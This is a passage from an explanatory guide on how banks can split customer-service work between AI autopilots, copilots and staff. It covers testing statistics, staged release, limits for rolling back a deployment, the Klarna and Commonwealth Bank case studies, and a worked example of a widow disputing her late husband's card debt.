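In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) reviewed that test's policies clause by clause and found 15 gaps or ambiguities in the airline's policy and two in an online shop's. The upgrade route was one of them, because the policy did not specify whether a passenger could combine two permitted steps. Three models succeeded in 37% of runs on the seven airline tasks affected by such problems, compared with 51% on the others. The shop's two gaps did no harm because code blocked the disputed actions.

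Cao also describes how the test's maintainers repaired the tasks one at a time. They allowed the upgrade route in one task and forbade it in another, although both depended on the same clause. One extra sentence in the policy would have settled both. A bank that handles each exception separately can easily treat two families differently under the same rule.

A newer test shows that AI still has trouble with the rules that do exist. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank's customer support with about 700 linked documents. Each task draws on an average of about 19 documents, according to *τ-knowledge*, an account by Sierra, the company that developed the test. When the test came out in March, models passed only about 40% of tasks even if they received the right documents at the start. In early December 2026, the best score was 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max, according to Artificial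 Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. An AI that reports "no rule applies" may therefore have missed one, so a person should search again before treating the case as new.

### Detecting that a case is new

A confidence threshold won't catch every exception, because a model can answer the wrong question with high confidence. In the phone case, the AI may classify a monthly phone contract as a subscription with 99% confidence, and that may be correct. Because the rule is to cancel subscriptions, the AI cancels the contract. But the bank needed to know whether the reason for cancelling subscriptions applies to a phone number that the family still uses.

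The deciding fact may also be missing from the conversation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes failures in which the right decision depends on information the model can't see. If the widow doesn't mention the security codes, the AI can't learn about them from the bank's records. The bank can reduce this risk by having the AI ask, before it cancels a service, whether anyone still uses it.

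Several checks can help with the facts a customer does mention. The simplest is to have the AI list those facts and mark any that the chosen rule doesn't cover. In the widow's case, it would mark "security codes". Most marked facts won't matter, so a second step should check whether any of them could change the decision.

Another check is to give the case to two different models. Borkakoty and colleagues found that, on unclear return requests, a model's repeated answers matched each other more often than they matched another model's answers. Asking one model five times may therefore produce the same doubtful answer five times. Disagreement between two models is a better sign that the policy is unclear.

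Sierra found that the weakest models searched the bank's documents once at the start and then relied on what they had found. The strongest searched again when a customer brought up something new, such as a medical emergency. An objection like "that's not my situation" should also prompt a new search, because the customer may be the first to notice that the standard answer doesn't fit.

There is little evidence on how well such checks work. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), AI correctly marked 11 of 13 known policy exceptions in 11 loan applications. It also found some that reviewers hadn't marked, and raised some false alarms. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 96%. The exceptions were also departures from the bank's existing rules, which should be easier to detect than a case that no rule covers.

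#### How a copilot can hide an exception

An adviser who searches the bank's procedures for "phone bill after a death" and finds nothing knows she has to ask someone. With a copilot, the same search may produce a well-written draft about cancelling subscriptions, with a link to a real policy. The draft is only the nearest standard answer, but it looks right, so she has no obvious reason to keep looking. Copilots have saved a good deal of time on moderately rare problems, but they have no earlier answers to learn from when a case is unprecedented.

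A copilot can show the nearest rule beside the facts that don't match it: "This procedure covers subscriptions. The customer says the number receives security codes." It should also let the adviser choose "none of these fits" and send the case to a specialist.

### From one decision to a rule

Some banks in the FCA's 2025 review let staff escalate such cases to a forum, which could devise an individual solution outside a strict reading of the bank's policy. The FCA listed this as good practice but gave no figures on how long the forums took or how their decisions turned out.

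Suppose the adviser sends the widow's request to such a forum. The next phone payment isn't due for ten days, so she leaves it in place and tells the widow when to expect an answer. A bereavement specialist, a lawyer and a fraud specialist discuss the case. Only the fraud specialist notices that whoever has the phone could also receive the codes for the husband's bank accounts. The forum decides to remove the number from the bank's own security settings, then let the £15 monthly payment continue for three months if the executor agrees.

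Someone then records the decision and the reason for it:

> We kept the phone payment going for three months because the family needs the number to get into other accounts. It will cost the estate £45, and the executor has agreed in writing. We first removed the number from our own security checks. We would have said no if the executor had objected or if we hadn't known who had the phone.

The last sentence may be the most useful because it shows the next adviser where the exception ends. A record that gave only the outcome could mislead both staff and AI. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that after small models had correctly allowed one exception, they more often wrongly allowed the next similar request. They also found that stating each item's status removed most of this effect.

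*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a faster way to turn decisions into rules. Its AI helps organise talks. When a speaker asks for something that no policy covers, such as presenting by video, the AI asks the organiser and saves the answer as a policy for future requests. This is convenient for one person's event, but in a bank it would turn one adviser's hurried judgement into a rule for every customer.

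A bank should usually wait for a few similar cases before writing a rule, unless the first one shows that many customers are at risk. At the £40 an hour used earlier, an hour of the three-person forum's time costs £120, while an adviser with a written rule could settle the same request in six minutes for £4. If writing and testing the rule costs £1,000, the bank recovers the money after nine cases. For a request that comes up once in ten years, a searchable record of the decision is enough.

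Before adopting the rule, the bank should ask the kind of questions Cao asked of each clause: whether it covers the situation, what happens at its limits, whether it fits with the other rules, and what it assumes. The bank should also state the rule's purpose in its wording. Unlike "Continue phone payments for three months," the wording "Keep the phone number working while the family needs it to reach other accounts" helps with a case the author didn't imagine, such as a tablet with its own number.

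After advisers have used the rule for a while without trouble, the bank can let AI approve the simplest requests. Code would check that the bank has verified the death, the executor has agreed, the payment is under £30 a month, and the number no longer unlocks the dead customer's own bank accounts. If any condition fails, an adviser decides. The forum should also set a date to review the rule, because the estate will no longer need to pay for the phone if other companies stop sending security codes by text.

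## Testing a mode and changing it

A firm can introduce AI into any contact through a staged release, such as letting AI approve the simplest phone payments only after advisers have used the rule for a while. The firm has to decide beforehand how much evidence each stage requires and which results would make it return the work to staff.

### A procedure for choosing

1. List the types of contact, using a sample of real messages instead of the menu on the firm's website. The menu may have entries for cards and payments but none for a debt in a dead man's name.
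2. Split each type into the five steps of a contact, from understanding the request to acting on the account.
3. Rule out the modes the law forbids for each step, and note what it requires of the others, such as a route to a person.
4. Estimate how often AI alone, staff alone and staff with a copilot get each step wrong, and what an error costs the firm and the customer.
5. Choose the mode with the lowest expected cost for each step, including customers' losses and waiting time.
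6. Test that mode on cases where the firm knows the right answer.
7. Release it in stages: a silent trial, then a copilot, then a limited autopilot.
8. Monitor the results, and go back a stage if they cross limits that the firm wrote down before the launch.

The estimates in the fourth step will be rough at first. Where they are little more than guesses, the firm should start with more human involvement than the calculation suggests, then replace the guesses with measurements from the later stages.

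### How many test cases are enough

Suppose AI makes a serious error in a share p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean test leaves plausible, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is slightly too high for very small tests, so the table uses the exact formula.

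| Cases with no serious error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 16 (the length of the Alaska court's final test) | 17% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that the AI's rate of serious errors is below 1 in 1,000, a firm needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error. If the AI makes one, the firm needs about 4,700 cases, and if it makes two, about 6,300. The AI has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is 1 in 1,000, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

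Some contacts need a less strict test. Under the break-even formula and the earlier figures for estate accounts, an autopilot costs less than a copilot if its error rate is below 1.2%, and about 250 cases without an error would show that it is. For a step that could reveal a customer's new address to a violent former partner, even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high.

The rule also holds only if the cases are independent and resemble the contacts the AI will handle. Fifty cases reworded sixty times each are not 3,000 independent cases, and cases the developers have already used to fix errors do not count. Reviewers must also recognise the errors. If they notice only 80% of the serious ones, 3,000 apparently clean cases rule out error rates above 1 in 800, rather than 1 in 1,000.

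### Why rare contacts are the hardest to test

A bank that receives 100,000 contacts a month might get 20 from relatives disputing a debt in a dead customer's name. At that rate, collecting 3,000 such cases would take twelve and a half years, and the bank would probably replace its AI model many times before then. Testing on 3,000 randomly chosen contacts wouldn't help, because on average they would include fewer than one of these disputes.

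The bank can test the AI on old cases. Five years of records would give it 1,200, enough to show an error rate below 0.25% if the AI handled all of them correctly. But those relatives were writing or talking to staff, and they might have told an AI less. The bank can also use another language model to simulate customers. This is quick and cheap, but the simulated customers will mostly have problems that somebody at the bank thought of.

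The bank can learn more by testing the steps separately. Far more than 20 customers a month report a death, and far more than 20 dispute a payment, so the bank can measure how well the AI recognises each. Separate tests don't measure how the steps affect each other, for example whether the AI stops looking for a dispute once it has recognised a death.

If the bank still can't show that an autopilot is safe, it can use a copilot or limit the AI to actions that are easy to undo. Relying on advisers may not be safer, though, because few banks have tested them on 3,000 cases either, and an adviser who sees one such dispute a year may handle it worse than the AI. The bank should therefore test its staff on the same past cases.

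### Getting it right every time

A model can do well on average and still fail a customer whose case it usually gets right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions came in groups of four closely related versions. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four versions, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

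The exam overstates how often AI fails at ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. It also uses single questions, so it can't show what happens in a long conversation, where mistakes could easily build up. If AI gets each of five steps right 97% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it gets all five right in only 86% of contacts.

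A bank can test consistency by writing each case in several ways. One widow might write "my husband passed", another "account holder deceased", and a third might mention the death only in her fourth message, in her second language. The bank runs every version several times and counts a case as passed only if the AI is right every time. It still needs the average error rate for its cost calculation, because that rate determines how many customers get a wrong answer. The bank can use the consistency results to check fairness, by seeing whether customers in the same position get the same treatment and whose way of writing leads to errors.

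Documents need a separate test. Bereaved customers send banks photographs of death certificates and wills, often taken at an angle. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

### Releasing it in stages

In a silent trial, the AI reads real contacts and records what it would have said and done, but neither customers nor advisers see any of it. An expert then compares its decisions with the advisers', without knowing which are which. This works well for checking whether the AI recognises when a contact involves a death or dispute, but it tests conversation poorly because after the first message the customer is answering the adviser's questions, not the AI's.

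A copilot's drafts go to advisers, so the firm can plant errors in them and measure how many the advisers catch. Before moving to an autopilot, the firm also needs an expert to review a sample of drafts, because a high share of unedited drafts doesn't show that the drafts were good. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish pay-later company Klarna, told CBS News that its staff had a copilot before its AI began to deal with customers directly.

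A limited autopilot handles a small, random share of eligible contacts, with low spending caps and only while staff are on duty. Advisers handle the rest, which serve as a comparison. Without random selection, the AI will tend to get the easy contacts and look better than it is. A firm needs roughly 6,500 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in repeat contacts from 20% to 22%, which is about the size of the estimated increase at Alibaba.

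If the results are good, the firm can expand the autopilot's use by raising the cap, adding night hours or including more customers. It should make one change at a time so that it can tell which one caused a problem. It should also permanently send a small random share of contacts, perhaps 5%, to staff. This costs money, but it lets the firm keep comparing the autopilot with staff and gives advisers practice on ordinary cases.

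#### What would reverse the choice

Once a firm has announced savings, its managers have a reason to explain away bad results, so the limits need to be in writing before the launch. A bank might adopt these:

- If the AI reveals one customer's details to another, it loses access to those records the same day.
- If the repeat-contact rate is two percentage points above the staff group's for a month, the contact type goes back to a copilot.
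- If vulnerable customers abandon tasks more often with AI than similar customers do with staff, they go straight to a person.
- If a new model fails any case in a fixed set that the old one passed, the bank doesn't install it until someone has found out why.

A copilot also needs limits. If planted errors and expert reviews show that advisers' checks aren't reducing mistakes, the bank should improve the checks or stop paying for them.

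Someone must have the authority to apply these limits without asking the manager whose budget depends on the savings. The firm must also keep people who can take the work back. New staff take months to train, so a firm that dismisses its specialists in the first month of an autopilot can't reverse the decision a month later.

### What to measure

Many firms judge an autopilot by containment, the share of contacts that never reach staff. Containment is easy to count, but it includes customers who give up as well as those whose problems are solved. Suppose a firm tests two versions of its AI on 1,000 contacts each.

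| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves the problem | 600 | 650 |
| Customer gives up | 300 | 50 |
| Customer reaches staff | 100 | 300 |
| Containment | 90% | 70% |

Version B solves more problems itself and loses far fewer customers, but a manager with a containment target would choose version A. Hiding the button for reaching a person would be the quickest way to raise containment further.

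Repeat contacts are a better measure, provided the firm counts them across all channels, since a customer whom the chatbot fails on Monday may phone on Tuesday. But repeat contacts can also fall because customers have given up. When Klarna reported a 25% drop in repeat inquiries, TechRadar suggested that some of it might reflect people's reluctance to use the chatbot again. A firm should also count abandoned tasks and check the account some weeks later to see whether the card arrived or the refund was paid.

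Upheld complaints, where the firm or an ombudsman agrees with the customer, are stronger evidence that something went wrong. But they arrive months late, and many grieving customers never complain, so a low number of upheld complaints is reassuring only if the other measures are good too.

The firm needs each of these figures separately for vulnerable groups, such as bereaved customers, people who use an interpreter and people with several drivers of vulnerability. Figures for small groups vary a lot from month to month, so it helps to combine several months of data and to phone a few dozen of these customers to ask what happened.

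### Klarna's return to hiring people

Klarna launched its AI assistant in early 2024. According to OpenAI, whose models the assistant used, it handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, and that they now resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of eleven. Fortune (2024) reported that the company expected a $40 million improvement in profit that year.

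The two times probably aren't comparable. At eleven minutes each, 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours, but 700 full-time employees work only about 110,000 hours a month. Unless each employee handled nearly four chats at once, many of the AI's chats must have been ones that staff would have finished in much less than eleven minutes. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried the assistant, found that it repeated the documentation accurately and soon passed him to a person.

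In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality". He said customers should always be able to reach a person. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that Klarna's new hiring scheme, which let freelance agents work from home and choose their hours, began with two people. A Klarna spokesperson told her the company was "very much still AI-first", although many news outlets reported the change as a retreat from AI. Klarna had never stopped using human agents. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that it was using a few thousand outsourced agents and hoped the new recruits would eventually replace them.

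By November 2025, Klarna's AI was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Siemiatkowski. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reports that customer service and operations costs still rose to $50 million in the third quarter, from $42 million a year earlier. But Klarna had 32% more active users, so the cost per user fell by about 10%.

The effect on quality is still disputed. Klarna says that satisfaction never dropped. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers to complicated questions, and that Klarna had laid off staff who knew the business well. Both accounts could be true if most questions were simple, because average satisfaction could then hold steady even if customers with complicated questions were less satisfied.

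As of 2026, Klarna has kept the autopilot and is trying to improve the service behind it. Siemiatkowski said in February that everyone who wants a human connection should get one, and Klarna has been recruiting its own customers as agents, according to CX Foundation (2026). He also expects Klarna's total workforce to fall from about 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030, as Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports. Klarna's newest product is a personal assistant for shopping and bookings, and customers approve the emails it drafts. Klarna is releasing it to a few people at a time from a waiting list, which is useful for both testing and publicity.

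### Commonwealth Bank's withdrawn job cuts

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced in 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. It withdrew the plan under pressure from the Finance Sector Union and called the announcement an "error". Calls had not fallen as the bank expected, according to IBTimes Australia's *Commonwealth Bank Axes 119 More Jobs in Fresh Round of Cuts* (2026). HMRC had made the same mistake a decade earlier. The bank could have monitored call numbers for a few months before announcing any cuts, at very little cost.

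The reversal concerned jobs, and the bank kept automating. A manager there said that about 84.6% of self-service messaging contacts in May 2026 were resolved entirely in that channel, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* (2026). This is close to a containment figure and is hard to interpret without knowing how the bank counts customers who stop typing. The same system can send a sensitive conversation to a specialist and use AI to supply summaries and possible replies, so the bank uses both an autopilot and a copilot in one service.

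Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* relays a Bloomberg report that Nutun, a South African company that supplied staff for the bank's online chat, has since cut hundreds of those roles as AI took over more of the work. The bank also cut about 300 of its own jobs in February 2026 and about 120 in April. How much AI contributed to these cuts is disputed. The union attributed only six of the April cuts to automation, and the bank says that AI wasn't the main cause of that round and that its workforce grew in the previous financial year. The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams* quotes an article in which the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote that "some work will be done by smaller teams".

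### A firm that kept its autopilot

Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores, has a chatbot that handles about 47% of customer service enquiries. Instead of eliminating around 8,500 jobs, it retrained many of the employees as interior design advisers, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. Its interior design business brought in €1.3 billion in 2024, and Ingka expects it to make up a growing share of revenue.

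That is a good commercial result, but it doesn't show how well the chatbot serves customers. Revenue from design advice could rise even if people with missing table legs gave up on the chat. IKEA's enquiries are also much less regulated and sensitive than a bank's. Nubank's satisfaction scores rose sharply as the bank let its AI do more, which is closer evidence that a financial firm can keep an autopilot and improve it. Banks can learn more from how Ingka handled its staff. It kept many of them, so people who know its products can take back some of the chatbot's work if needed.

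IBTimes UK also cites a CNBC report that around half of the companies that replaced employees with AI went through a costly reversal. That figure covers only firms that replaced people, so it is weak evidence about firms that added AI and kept their staff. Companies publicise their successes and journalists look for embarrassing reversals, so these cases can't show how often autopilots succeed.

### A widow disputes her late husband's debt

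At nine one evening, a woman in England messages the bank that issued her late husband's credit card. She has received a letter asking for £2,400. She writes that she is the executor of his will and that he paid off the card in March, a week before he died. She says she doesn't know how she is supposed to find the money.

She doesn't have to pay, because the card was in his name alone and any debt belongs to his estate. In her message she also reports a death, makes a complaint and hints at financial trouble. The bank receives too few messages like hers to have tested an autopilot on the whole case, but it can still use one for several of the steps.

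| Step | Mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the death and the dispute, and log her exact words as a complaint | Autopilot | The deadline has started, and a complaint logged by mistake costs little |
| Pause collection letters, calls and interest | Autopilot, by program code | The bank can easily undo it, and UK rules require a pause in collection if the dispute may be valid |
| Reply that evening: acknowledge the death, say that she needn't pay anything now, and offer a call or a chat with a named adviser | Autopilot, with wording that staff approved in advance | She shouldn't spend the night thinking she owes £2,400 |
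| Hold the first conversation and ask whether she has enough to live on | Copilot | She may need sympathy or urgent help, and the adviser will own the case until it is settled |
| Verify the death | Autopilot for an exact match with official records; otherwise a person | A near match could be another customer, and AI is less reliable with photographed documents |
| Confirm that she may act for the estate | Draft and approve | AI can compare her identity with the will, but a person should look for signs of a dispute before showing her his records |
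| Find the March payment | Copilot | AI searches quickly, but an investigator must ask what the search left out |
| Decide whether the estate owes the money | A person, who records a view before seeing the AI's | The sum is above the AI's cap, and only a person may refuse her claim |
| Explain the decision | Copilot: the adviser phones her, and AI drafts the letter | She can ask questions, and code checks that the letter includes her right to go to the ombudsman |
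| Correct the balance, refund the interest and tell the credit agencies | Autopilot, after the investigator approves | The steps are fixed, and software is less likely to forget one |
| Check a month later that no more letters have gone out | Autopilot, which alerts the adviser to any problem | A separate collections system may not have received the correction |

The AI finds no payment of £2,400 on the card account and writes in its draft that the debt stands. The investigator has already noted that she wants to see where the money went, so she opens the husband's current account. He did pay £2,400 in March, using the number of a card that the bank had replaced in January. The payment has been in a holding account ever since, and the AI had no permission to search holding accounts. The adviser phones the widow that afternoon, and the bank adds holding accounts to the AI's search and adds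 this case to its test set.
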